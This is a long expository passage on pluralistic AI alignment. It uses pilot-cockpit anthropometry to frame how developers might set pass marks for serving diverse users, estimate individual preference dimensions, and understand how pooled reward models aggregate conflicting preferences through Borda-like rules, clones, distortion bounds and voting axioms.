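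Some people never use the assistant but are affected by it, such as a job applicant whose letter a manager asks it to summarise. The manager may want one line, while the applicant would want the summary to mention a career break and the reason for it. LaCroix separates the people who build, sell or use a system from those it only affects, and expects the most serious misalignment where the two groups are distinct.

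A developer need not give all these people equal weight, but the statement of the target population should include that choice. Such statements are often missing. Only 29 of the 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related subjects in Wu and Bodhwani's survey specified both a form of pluralism and a real group of people against which to measure it.

### What a pilot must reach and see

Zehner next had to decide what it means for a pilot to fit the T-38, a supersonic training jet. The general military standards were a poor guide. One required pilots to reach controls such as the landing gear handle with their shoulder harness locked. Pilots don't normally fly that way, and with the harness locked, a man of average size couldn't reach many of the controls.

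He drafted requirements with the help of a panel of eight instructors who taught others to fly the aircraft, and he watched pilots handle emergencies in a simulator. He then sent 40 instructors a list of 33 controls and control positions and asked which ones a pilot must reach in an emergency with a locked harness. The final list contained only the ejection handles, the harness lock, the throttles and the rudder pedals with their brakes. It left out the forward positions of the control stick. These are hard to reach in a tight turn, but pushing the stick forward reduces the forces on the pilot, who can then lean further.

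To find the eye height each manoeuvre required, instructors flew it from their normal seat position and then repeated it with the seat an inch lower each time, until they judged the view unsafe. Rejoining a formation was the most demanding manoeuvre and required an eye height of 29.5 inches above the seat. Landing without flaps required 29.3 inches, and flying in close formation required only about 28. Experienced pilots can land with a worse view by using cues at the edge of their vision, but the instructors were adamant that students shouldn't learn that way, so the safe threshold may depend on the pilot's experience.

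In this method, people who know the work choose a short list of tasks and set a pass mark for each, assuming bad conditions. The method only partly transfers to an AI assistant. T-38 pilots all do the same job, but people use an assistant for different things, such as recipes or tax returns, so each user may need their own list.

### Four pass marks for a model

A minimum rating is the simplest requirement. A developer might ask people to rate answers from 1 to 100 and count someone as accommodated if they give at least 60 on every task. But people use scales differently, so two people may be equally happy with an answer that one rates 55 and the other 70, and only the second counts as accommodated.

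A cap on regret deals with part of this problem. Regret is how much worse a policy is for a person than the policy that would be best for that person:

regret = rating of the best policy for this person − rating of the actual policy.

Suppose the cap on regret is 10 points. Someone who rates the assistant 55, and would rate their ideal version 60, has a regret of 5 and passes. Someone who rates it 70 but would rate their ideal version 95 has a regret of 25 and fails. A person who marks everything 15 points lower than others do has the same regret as before, because the 15 points cancel. Regret is also often convex, which helps when testing extreme users. But a person who rates the assistant 20 and could get no better than 25 would also pass, so the developer needs to set a minimum rating too. The developer also has to estimate how each person would rate a policy they may never have seen.

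Another option is to count people as served if they prefer the assistant to a named alternative, such as a search engine. If the threshold is a simple majority, a user who prefers the assistant's answers for seven questions out of ten counts as served. The result depends heavily on the alternative. In Kirk and colleagues' American sample, even the most popular model was people's first choice only about 45% of the time when they saw it with up to three others. The result also depends on how ties are counted. Participants in HUMAINE declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety. At that rate, two otherwise evenly matched models would each be strictly better in 17.5% of comparisons and at least as good in 82.5%, so the treatment of ties could decide whether a model seems to serve few people or most.

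The rule closest to Zehner's list forbids serious failure on any listed task. One task might be to explain a medicine label, with the requirement that the reader learns the correct dose. Someone who likes every other answer but misreads the dose does not count as served. Moral questions have no answer key, but people can judge failure themselves. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses CoVal, a dataset in which participants rank four answers to an ethical prompt and may flag any of them as unacceptable. The paper counts every answer a participant leaves unflagged as approved by that participant. Because flagging is optional, some participants may have left answers unflagged without approving of them.

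### Allowing one miss

Requiring people to pass every test is strict, and relaxing the rule slightly can change the result a great deal. In Moroney and Smith's data on naval aviators, 47% of men were within the 5th and 95th percentiles on all 13 measurements. Without any change to the cockpit, allowing one miss would add another 355 men and raise the accommodated fraction to 70%, and allowing two would raise it to 81%.

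For an assistant, suppose that each of n requirements suits a share p of users and that the complaints are unrelated. The share with at most one complaint is

pⁿ + n(1 − p)pⁿ⁻¹.

If five requirements each suit 90% of users and complaints are independent, 59% of users have no complaint and 92% have at most one. If the same 10% of users have all the complaints, both figures are 90%. A developer can therefore compare the two figures to see whether exclusion comes from many people with one complaint each or from a few people whom the assistant suits badly throughout.

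Allowing one miss treats every requirement alike, so a pilot who can reach everything except the ejection handles would still pass. Zehner's alternative was to shorten the list to the requirements that matter and allow no misses. A developer could likewise treat giving the correct dose as essential and emoji use as optional, and report the two results separately.

### Preferences a developer refuses to serve

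Some users want things that would harm others. A man might ask an assistant to help him read his former partner's messages. He would rate the assistant higher for helping, but his former partner doesn't rate it. A list of requirements can protect people who give no rating. The T-38's minimum eye height already protects other crews, because a pilot who can't see the formation while rejoining it endangers them. Pilots don't want collisions, but some users do want the harmful result, so protecting others means leaving those users unsatisfied.

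Kirk and colleagues ask whether there are limits to "legitimate" feedback. They mention preferences that may be bad for the person who holds them, such as wanting a humanlike assistant despite evidence of harm, and preferences that are incompatible with other people's interests, such as wanting an "anti-woke" model that argues back when others favour neutrality. The second example conflicts with what other people want, but it doesn't harm them the way stealing a password would. If a clash with other people's wishes is enough to disqualify a preference, a developer can disqualify either side of any dispute and then report that the remaining users agree.

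This is a serious objection, and military size limits are a precedent for it. The best reply is that a developer can state each exclusion and count it separately. It helps to exclude the preference rather than the person, because the man who wanted his former partner's messages may also need help with a tax return. Suppose an assistant meets every requirement for 700 of 1,000 people. Of the rest, 60 are dissatisfied only because it refuses harmful requests, 90 only because it won't take their side in politics, and 150 for other reasons.

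| Preferences struck out | Accommodated fraction |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Harmful requests | 76% |
| Harmful requests and political partisanship | 85% |

A developer who publishes only the 85% figure conceals the political decision about which requests to exclude. If the developer publishes all three rows, a reader who accepts the first exclusion but not the second can use the 76% figure. The table doesn't show which exclusions are right, and the developer still decides which requests go in each row.

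CoVal offers a partial check on that power. Its participants rank the answers twice, once by personal preference and once by what they think would be best for the world. If most people who want a certain kind of help for themselves also rank it last for the world, the developer has more than its own judgment to justify a refusal. The rankings still leave out the former partner's view, which a developer can learn only by surveying people who have been in that position.

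## Measuring preferences and finding how many dimensions matter

Every requirement a designer adds means more measurements, and many of them are correlated. People with long shins tend to have long arms, so a designer who knows one length can partly predict the other. Ergonomists use principal component analysis to find how many separate kinds of variation a list of measurements contains. Alignment researchers now apply closely related methods to preferences.

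### Six measurements of a pilot

Zehner illustrates the method with six measurements of women who could become pilots. Three describe the seated torso (sitting height, eye height and shoulder height) and three describe the limbs (buttock-to-knee length, knee height and arm span). The first step is to convert each measurement into a standard score, the number of standard deviations a person is above or below the mean. Each measurement then has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 6.

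The first component is the weighted sum of the six scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give more variance. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on up to the sixth. A component's variance is its eigenvalue, and the six eigenvalues add up to 6.

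For two measurements with correlation r, the components are their sum, with variance 1 + r, and their difference, with variance 1 − r. Sitting height and eye height have a correlation of 0.98, so their sum accounts for 99% of the variance. For sitting height and buttock-to-knee length, the correlation is 0.51 and the sum accounts for only 76%.

Among the six measurements, those of the torso correlate with each other at 0.86 to 0.98, and those of the limbs at 0.77 to 0.87. Torso measurements correlate with limb measurements at only 0.45 to 0.58, and the components reflect this split.

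| Component | Eigenvalue | Share of variance | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.23 | 70.6% | Overall size |
| Second | 1.16 | 19.3% | Long limbs and short torso, or the reverse |
| Third | 0.27 | 4.6% | Long arms and short legs, or the reverse |
| Other three | 0.33 | 5.6% | Small remaining differences |

A woman's first two scores approximately describe her body. If she is one standard deviation above average on both, each measurement's estimated distance from the mean, in standard deviations, is the sum of its correlations with the two components. Her estimated sitting height is 34.6 inches, which is 0.89 − 0.41 = 0.48 standard deviations above the mean, and her estimated knee height is 21.3 inches, which is 0.85 + 0.45 = 1.30 standard deviations above the mean. Zehner dropped the third component because it added so little, and used the first two to build the extreme bodies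 for testing cockpits.

Two components are enough here because the measurements are closely related. If n measurements have an average correlation of r, adding their standard scores with equal weights gives a component with a variance of 1 + (n − 1)r. Zehner's average correlation is 0.66, which gives 4.3 out of 6. (His printed correlations imply a first eigenvalue of 4.32 rather than 4.23, so the two tables may come from slightly different samples.)

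If ten measurements all correlated with one another at only 0.2, the first component would explain 28% of the variance and the first two together 36%. Faces are probably closer to this case than limbs are, since jaw width is a poor predictor of nose length. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health still uses two components to choose people for testing respirators. According to *Characterization of small-to-medium head-and-face dimensions for developing respirator fit test panels*, the institute's method starts from ten measurements, four of them of the nose, and sorts people into eight cells. Two people in the same cell can have differently shaped noses, so a mask that seals on one may leak on the other.

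### From measurements to choices

To infer preferences from choices, researchers usually use a factor model, which Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write in this form:

reward of response y for person i = w_i1 × f_1(y) + w_i2 × f_2(y) + … + w_iK × f_K(y)

Each f is a feature of the response, such as its length, and is the same for everyone. Each w is the weight, possibly negative, that person i gives to that feature. The reward is the dot product of the person's weight vector and the response's feature vector. As in an ordinary reward model, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two rewards into a probability, but here the gap depends on who is choosing.

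For example, suppose response A is one unit longer and one unit more cautious than response B. A reader with weights of 0.8 on length and −0.5 on caution has a gap of 0.3 and picks A 57% of the time. A reader with weights of −0.6 on length and 0.2 on caution has a gap of −0.4 and picks A 40% of the time.

To estimate the weights and features, Shenfeld and colleagues start with a table that has a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. Singular value decomposition, which is closely related to principal component analysis, finds the few patterns that best reproduce this table, and these provide first guesses. Training then adjusts the weights and features together until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The first guesses matter because this joint problem has many false solutions. A neural network computes the features from the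 text, so the model can also score responses that nobody has judged.

For a new user, the developer keeps the features and estimates only the weights, using ordinary logistic regression. Shenfeld and colleagues also choose each question by finding the one whose answer they can least predict from the user's earlier choices. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

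A fixed weight on length implies that longer is always better or always worse, however long the answer gets. On a two-sided dimension, each person instead has an ideal. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from an ideal length L, the reward is

−(length − L)² = −length² + 2L × length − L².

The last term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in any comparison. Length and its square remain, so one preference dimension can need two features. PAL, a rival method that Shenfeld and colleagues tested, uses the distance from an ideal point directly.

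### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Even unlimited choices would not determine what the features are. Doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves all predictions unchanged. Replacing length and caution with their sum and difference also leaves them unchanged, with the first reader's weights becoming 0.15 and 0.65 instead of 0.8 and −0.5. The same is true of any reversible mixing of the features, provided the weights are adjusted to match. Principal component analysis gives a unique set of components by requiring them to be uncorrelated and ordered by variance, but this is a convention and may not match how people think about answers.

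The number of features needed also depends on modelling conventions, such as whether weights can be negative. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated data. A model that allowed negative weights needed one feature to reach 89% accuracy, while a model that forbade them needed two, because it had to represent liking and disliking separately.

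The features' names are even less reliable. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write examples of six traits from the same instructions, then compared the directions these examples defined inside a reward model. On a scale where 1 means identical and −1 means opposite, the two versions of creativity scored 0.95, but the two versions of repetition scored −0.25. A researcher who labels a dimension "repetition" could therefore partly reverse its meaning by using a different model to write the examples.

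Comparisons also cannot show preferences about a trait, such as humour, that never varied between the paired responses. For this reason, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. When a trait does vary, the measured preference can still differ between datasets. Arena's voters lean towards longer answers, but Eldagla and colleagues found that the longer answer won only 50.8% of comparisons in the Community Alignment dataset. Like the near-even split over emoji, this could reflect either indifference or opposing tastes.

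To learn what people differ on, researchers also need to know who made each choice. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) applies the method to pooled comparisons and extracts 2,048 or 4,096 directions, one for each number in the model's internal representation. According to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), the first direction reflects the majority's preference and others capture different aspects. But these directions describe how preferred responses differ from rejected ones, and people may agree about many of them.

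In a simulation in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, when training pooled choices without tracking who made them, adding personal weights afterwards predicted new users' choices no better than a single shared model. When training tracked who made each choice, ten choices from a new user were enough to predict about 70% of that user's other choices.

### How little each person supplies

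The number of comparisons per person varies widely between studies. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) had an average of 3.84 training examples per PRISM participant. Eldagla and colleagues selected 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs per person.

These numbers limit what anyone can infer. If someone picks the longer answer in 10 of 15 comparisons, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 85%, so they may actually prefer shorter answers. If they pick it in 150 of 225, the range narrows to between 60% and 73%. These ranges are for a single trait, whereas a factor model has to estimate several from the same choices.

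Another gap in PRISM is that its participants wrote their own prompts, so they didn't judge the same pairs of answers. Anthropometrists would have the same problem if they measured one recruit's arm and another's leg. Shenfeld and colleagues filled the gap by having language models play the participants, which gave them 50 judgments per prompt, but none of the added judgments came from people.

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between asking more people and asking each person more questions. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* derives a limit on a trained model's error, which is lowest when every comparison comes from a different person. With a fixed group of raters, some error remains however many questions they answer, because they may not resemble everyone else. But a single answer reveals almost nothing about the person who gave it. A sensible compromise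 would be to learn the features from many people and then question a smaller group at length. Another option is to have people give feedback in their own words, as *From Weights to Words* (2026) does, because each binary choice carries so little information.

### How many dimensions the evidence supports

Researchers usually judge a preference model by its held-out accuracy, the share of choices left out of training that it predicts correctly. If people differ on several dimensions, a model with personal weights should be more accurate than a single shared model. The table includes results from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026).

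| Study | Data | Shared model | With personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | PRISM | 62.5% | 71.0%, affected by a bug |
| Lee and colleagues | PRISM | 60.1% | 61.8% |
| Lee and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| Eldagla and colleagues | PRISM | 63% | No measurable gain |
| Eldagla and colleagues | Community Alignment | 67% | No measurable gain |
| Lee and colleagues | Simulated users with very diverse tastes | 90.4% | 95.3% |

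The large gain that Bose and colleagues reported is unreliable. Their released code formatted each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected one as a programming list, so a model could pick the winner by looking for brackets and quotation marks. When Eldagla and colleagues ran this code, the method reached about 98% accuracy on held-out comparisons. After they corrected the formatting, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than that of the existing reward model the method was built on. Bose and colleagues confirmed to them that the bug had affected the published figures.

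Lee and colleagues represent each person's tastes as a probability distribution, which is wider for someone who has made few or inconsistent choices. On PRISM, their method beat the shared model by 1.7 percentage points. An earlier method of this kind, variational preference learning, scored 59.2%, slightly below the shared model.

Eldagla and colleagues tested personal weights more directly. They split each person's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part, trained both, then set the personal parts to zero. On Community Alignment, this changed accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, less than the 0.19-point variation between runs. The result combines models with 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 dimensions. Restricting the test to people with at least 200 comparisons made no difference. For people outside the training data, personal weights learned from five comparisons lowered accuracy by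 1.2 points.

A null result could mean that the method is too weak to find differences, so the researchers tested it by giving two groups of PRISM participants opposite artificial preferences. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong differences with this much data, but it could still miss weak ones or ones that its reward model doesn't represent well. Even with simulated users, it matched only about half of them to their own tastes.

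Movva and colleagues, however, report that personal weights improved predictions on Community Alignment. They used a small set of interpretable features and applied personal weights only to the subjective ones, which left fewer weights to estimate for each person. That may explain the difference, but no study has compared the two approaches on the same people.

Several papers give a specific number of dimensions, but they count different things. Shenfeld and colleagues used language models as raters on PRISM prompts and found that accuracy improved little beyond six features. That number may reflect how the language models simulate people. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of Movva and colleagues' work, finds that 5 to 10 plain-language concepts account for much of the signal in six datasets. Those concepts predict which answers are preferred,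 and people may agree on most of them.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested their method on 28 volunteers. After making 15 choices each, the volunteers preferred personalised answers to GPT-4o's usual ones 67% of the time. The comparison didn't include answers tuned to the volunteers' average taste, so part of the gain may come from preferences they shared.

These results don't justify any particular number of dimensions. They do show that one shared direction captures most of what current methods can predict.

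That need not mean people are alike, because modest differences in taste barely change prediction accuracy. Fradkin and colleagues' estimates for length imply that, if tastes are normally distributed, the 9% of users who prefer the shorter answer pick it only about 53% of the time on average. A model given each user's taste would change which answer it predicts only for these users, and its accuracy on them would rise by about 7 percentage points. Across all users, accuracy would rise by about 0.6 points, even on pairs that differ only in length. For the other 91%, knowing the user's taste changes only how confident the prediction should be.

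Lee and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On PRISM, the shared model's predicted probabilities were off by an average of 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for their personalised model. This improvement is much larger than the 1.7-point gain in accuracy, although it may also come from a training method that discourages overconfidence. A developer who wants to know how strongly people differ should therefore look at predicted probabilities as well as accuracy.

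### Disagreement or a change of mind

The best personalised model on PRISM still mispredicts 38% of choices. Some of these errors come from lasting differences between people that the model has missed, and others from people who would choose differently if asked again. A single round of choices can't separate the two.

If 60% of people choose answer A over answer B, everyone may be undecided and pick A with a probability of 60%, or 60% of people may always pick A while the rest always pick B. If researchers asked everyone again a week later, 52% would repeat their choice in the first case (0.6² + 0.4²) and all of them would in the second. The best possible prediction of an individual's choice would be right 60% of the time in the first case and every time in the second.

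None of the studies in the table had people repeat a judgment, so it isn't clear how far 62% is from the best achievable accuracy. If people chose their preferred answer only 65% of the time, current models would be close to that limit, but if they did so 90% of the time, most of what can be predicted would still be missing from the models. Chen and colleagues found that differences between people persist across conversations, which suggests that the errors aren't all noise but doesn't show how much is.

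Inconsistent choices can also have a good reason. Lee and colleagues describe two PRISM participants who each made ten comparisons. One favoured two styles of answer, and the other favoured five. Their model assigns more uncertainty to the second person's tastes. But that person may have firm preferences that depend on the question, such as wanting warmth in a conversation about grief and brevity in one about train times. Repeating the same questions would help show whether preferences depend on the topic or change with mood.

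### Small components that decide who is served

A component can account for almost none of the variance and still determine whether someone fits. Zehner's sixth component accounts for only 0.4% of the variance. It is probably close to the difference between sitting height and eye height, or the distance from a pilot's eyes to the top of her head. His figures imply that this distance averages 4.5 inches, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of an inch. Once a pilot adjusts the seat to bring her eyes to the right height, her headroom depends only on this distance. The distance varies by nearly an inch between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and Zehner recommends a minimum clearance of one inch. A designer who kept only the first two components would lose this measurement.

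Zehner warns against dropping measurements because they look redundant. Sitting height and shoulder height are closely correlated, but sitting height determines headroom and shoulder height determines where the harness attaches. A problem may also not show up in the measurements at all. With the seat fully raised, 13 of 19 people tested in the T-38 couldn't move the control stick through its full range because their thighs were in the way. This interference had almost no correlation with any of their body measurements, and Zehner found it only by putting people in the cockpit.

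Held-out accuracy can hide a similar problem in an assistant. Suppose 2% of users rely on screen readers that garble tables, and one comparison in ten involves a table. A model that omits this need does no better than chance on these users' table comparisons, while a model that includes it gets them all right. Including it raises overall accuracy by 0.02 × 0.10 × 50, or 0.1 percentage points, less than the variation between runs in Eldagla and colleagues' experiment. A developer who kept only the dimensions that measurably improve accuracy would drop this one and leave 2% of users with answers they can't read. To avoid that, the developer has to start from the list of requirements and ask people about each one directly, even when it explains almost none of the variation in their choices.

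## What one reward model does with conflicting preferences

When training an assistant, developers usually fit a single reward model to everyone's comparisons rather than estimating different people's tastes separately. This is aggregation, which turns many people's preferences into one ranking, score or policy. The fitted scores resolve disagreements by a definite rule, though few developers choose that rule deliberately.

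### What the fitted scores match

Suppose that, for one prompt, a developer knows the share P(y, z) of people who prefer response y to response z, for every pair. Each response gets its own score r. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that y beats z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t). Fitting the model means choosing the scores that minimise

−Σ P(y, z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z)), summed over all ordered pairs.

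At the minimum, changing any single score no longer helps. Setting the derivative for each response y to zero gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y, z).

The left side is y's predicted average win rate, and the right side is its actual average win rate. The fit matches each response's average win rate, but not necessarily the result of any particular pair. Raising a response's score always raises the left side, so the response with the higher average win rate gets the higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

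The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks candidates by their average win rate. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that reward models follow this rule when the data contain "hidden context", which is anything that affects a choice but is missing from the training data, such as who made it. Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a separate score for every response.

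The candidates can also be whole policies. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that Arena ranks models by fitting the same formula to its votes. Suppose 100 users in three groups compare three policies. The table shows each policy's utility, a number for how much it is worth to a user.

| | Group A (48 users) | Group B (32 users) | Group C (20 users) | Average utility |
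|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 7.00 |
| Policy 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5.92 |
| Policy 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.94 |

If every user always picks the policy with the higher utility, policy 2 beats policy 1 by 52 to 48, and each of them beats policy 3 by 80 to 20. In total, policy 1 has 128 wins, policy 2 has 132 and policy 3 has 40. Policy 2 therefore gets the highest fitted score, 1.42, compared with 1.36 for policy 1 and 0 for policy 3.

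Policy 1 nevertheless has the highest average utility. If policy 2 replaced it, each member of group A would lose 4 points, or 192 in total, while groups B and C together would gain only 84. The comparisons count how many people prefer a policy but don't measure how strongly they prefer it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues express this in percentiles, which an ergonomist would recognise. A response's percentile for one person is the share of all responses that the person likes less, and the average of its percentiles over everyone is its Borda count. A response that someone badly needs and one that someone else slightly prefers can both be at the 90th percentile. Ranking by Borda count favours responses that most people find fairly good over those that some love and others hate. Critics of Borda say this rewards blandness.

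The rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If group A's users pretended to like policy 2 least, policy 3 would beat it by 68 to 32. Policy 2's wins would fall from 132 to 84, and group A's favourite would lead with 128.

### Adding a near-copy

A policy's average win rate depends on which other policies are in the dataset. Suppose the developer adds a slightly worse copy of policy 1, with utilities of 9.9, 4.9 and 2.9 for the three groups.

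| | Wins against policy 1 | Against the copy | Against policy 2 | Against policy 3 | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | – | 100 | 48 | 80 | 128 | 228 |
| Copy of policy 1 | 0 | – | 48 | 80 | – | 128 |
| Policy 2 | 52 | 52 | – | 80 | 132 | 184 |
| Policy 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 | – | 40 | 60 |

Policy 1 now leads, although nobody's preferences have changed, because it gains 100 wins over its copy while policy 2 gains only 52. The copy scores far below the original, even though everyone values it almost as much.

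This reversal depends on all 100 users noticing a difference of 0.1. If they split evenly between the original and the copy, policy 2 would stay ahead by 184 wins to 178. But an exact copy can reverse other rankings. Suppose answer X beats Y by 60 to 40 and ties with Z, while Y beats Z by 65 to 35. X leads Y by 110 total wins to 105. Adding an exact copy of Z to the dataset puts Y ahead of X by 170 to 160.

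Near-copies are common in preference data because a language model asked the same question repeatedly produces many paraphrases of a few answers. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that adding near-copies can substantially change the scores from standard training. Their remedy gives an answer less weight the more similar answers there are. If the two copies of Z each counted half, X would lead again by 110 to 105. In a test with language models as annotators, adding near-copies changed the weighted scores much less than it changed the standard ones.

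The remedy needs a measure of how similar two answers are, and it works only if similar answers have similar win rates. It would therefore not work for the case in the table above, where everyone picks the original over an almost identical copy.

Many developers change the rule without meaning to. According to Halpern and colleagues, they often have several annotators judge each pair and keep only the majority's choice. The fitted reward model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. Policy 2 wins all its contests with or without the copy, so it stays in first place. The drawback is that a majority of 52 now counts the same as one of 80.

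### How much average utility pooling can lose

Real people don't choose with perfect consistency, and their inconsistency shows something about how much they care. Suppose the 100 users choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using their own utilities. Group A's members, for whom policy 1 is worth 4 points more than policy 2, pick policy 1 over policy 2 98% of the time. Group C's members prefer policy 2 by only 1 point, so they still pick policy 1 27% of the time. The expected wins become 125 for policy 1, 112 for policy 2 and 63 for policy 3, so the policy with the highest average utility now leads.

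Gölz and colleagues assume choices of this kind when they ask how far pooling can go wrong. They measure the damage by distortion:

distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy.

With perfectly consistent choices, the distortion in the three-group example is 7.00 / 5.92, or 1.18. Gölz and colleagues look for the worst-case distortion over all possible populations. They consider one prompt at a time and assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that comparisons are unlimited, and that a person picks y over z with probability σ(η × (utility of y − utility of z)), where η measures how consistent people are. A person picks a perfect answer (utility 1) over a worthless one (utility 0) 73% of the time when η is 1 and 99.3% of the time when η is 5.

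The results depend on the quantity

D = (η / 4) / (σ(η) − ½),

which compares the influence of mild and strong preferences. For small differences in utility, the probability of choosing the better answer rises by η/4 per unit of utility. Over the full range from 0 to 1, it rises by only σ(η) − ½. Per unit of utility, a mild preference can therefore count up to D times as much as the strongest one. D is 1.08 when η is 1, 2.5 when η is 5, and 5 when η is 10.

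If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D. Suppose η is 5 and one special answer gives 20% of users a utility of 1, while every other answer gives them 0. The other 80% get 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from any other. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others, but it wins only 50% of its comparisons because the majority's many mild preferences cancel out the minority's few strong ones. Comparisons between the other answers are also even, so no amount of such data can identify the best answer.

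| Method | Worst-case distortion if training can change the model freely | Worst case if the model must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward model | At most D², and at least about η when η is large | Can grow exponentially with η |
| Nash learning from human feedback | D | D |
| Any method with one comparison per user | At least D | At least D |

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any other permitted policy. It does not score answers, and the policy can mix several if no single one beats all the rest. The method's guarantee comes from comparing this policy directly with the best permitted one. Because people prefer its answers at least half the time, D limits how much more utility the best policy can provide. A pooled reward model compares each policy only with a typical response,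 so the factor D can apply twice.

These bounds concern average utility in the worst case, and Nash learning can do worse in a particular case. In the three-group example with consistent users, it would choose policy 2 every time, because policy 2 beats both other policies. Its distortion would then be 1.18, the same as the pooled model's.

The limit is weaker when each person makes more than one comparison. Halpern and colleagues describe later results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover how common each kind of preference is. This requires the developer to record which choices came from the same person.

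### Comparisons of answers the model never writes

The exponential loss in the table arises when the answers people compare differ greatly from those the starting model writes. Suppose η is 5 and 97% of users get a utility of 0.2 from answer a, nothing from b and 1 from c. The other 3% get 1 from b and nothing from a or c. Nearly everyone prefers c, but the starting model almost never writes it and the limit on training prevents much change, so in practice the choice is between a, with an average utility of 0.19, and b, with 0.03.

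If c appears in the comparisons 150 times as often as a or b, the scores of a and b depend almost entirely on how they do against c. Answer b beats c 3.6% of the time and a beats it 3.2% of the time, so b scores higher than a. Training then moves the model towards an answer that is worthless to 97% of users, and average utility is about a sixth of what it could have been. When η is 10, average utility in a similar example can be about 1/500 of what it could have been.

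*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the starting model writes it. They analysed a version of the standard method that caps the scores. Its worst-case distortion is roughly proportional to η × B, where B is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between those two frequencies. With no mismatch, the distortion is at most proportional to η, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

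This removes much of the reason for alarm about exponential losses, and developers can check the size of the mismatch. The mismatch starts small under the standard procedure, in which people compare answers from the model about to be trained. A developer who reuses comparisons of other models' answers may lose that protection.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show how to train one policy for an assistant that knows which named, possibly overlapping groups a user belongs to. The policy achieves the bound D for every group at once, compared with the best fixed policy for that group. If a group's members share a favourite answer that the policy is free to give, their distortion approaches 1, so they lose almost nothing.

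Training a separate policy for every combination of groups would spread the data too thinly, since ten overlapping groups can form 1,023 combinations. The new method uses each comparison to update all of the user's groups. Brodkey and colleagues tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Choosing among a model's millions of possible answers is much harder than choosing among four coffees.

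### When scores contradict a unanimous choice

The discussion so far has assumed that every response has its own score. Real reward models compute scores from features of the text, which can cause a failure that the Borda count alone would not.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues judged reward models by two axioms from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of responses, and the model can represent that ranking, the scores reproduce it. They studied linear reward models, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features, and proved that the standard way of fitting the weights can violate both axioms, as can a wide range of similar methods.

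*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the first failure with an example that needs only one annotator. The annotator might, for instance, give helpfulness a weight of 0.5 and politeness a weight of 1.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Politeness | Value to the annotator | Approximate fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
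| c | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.01 |

Suppose the squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1. The best fit then puts almost all the weight on helpfulness, because that gives the highest probability to a beating both b and c. The model therefore scores c below b, even though the only annotator it learned from prefers c to b. With several annotators, the weights need no explicit limit. Disagreement limits them in a similar way, because training heavily penalises a large gap between two scores whenever someone prefers the lower-scored option.

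Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail with more complex reward models, whose scores are polynomials of any fixed degree or come from small neural networks. They also show that better data can restore Pareto optimality for linear models in an idealised case, where the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. Pairwise majority consistency can fail even in that case.

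Ge and colleagues instead propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top, giving priority to responses that win the most majority contests and skipping any choice that would contradict a unanimous preference or that no set of weights could produce. The rule satisfies both axioms under the assumption that a linear model can represent each annotator's ranking.

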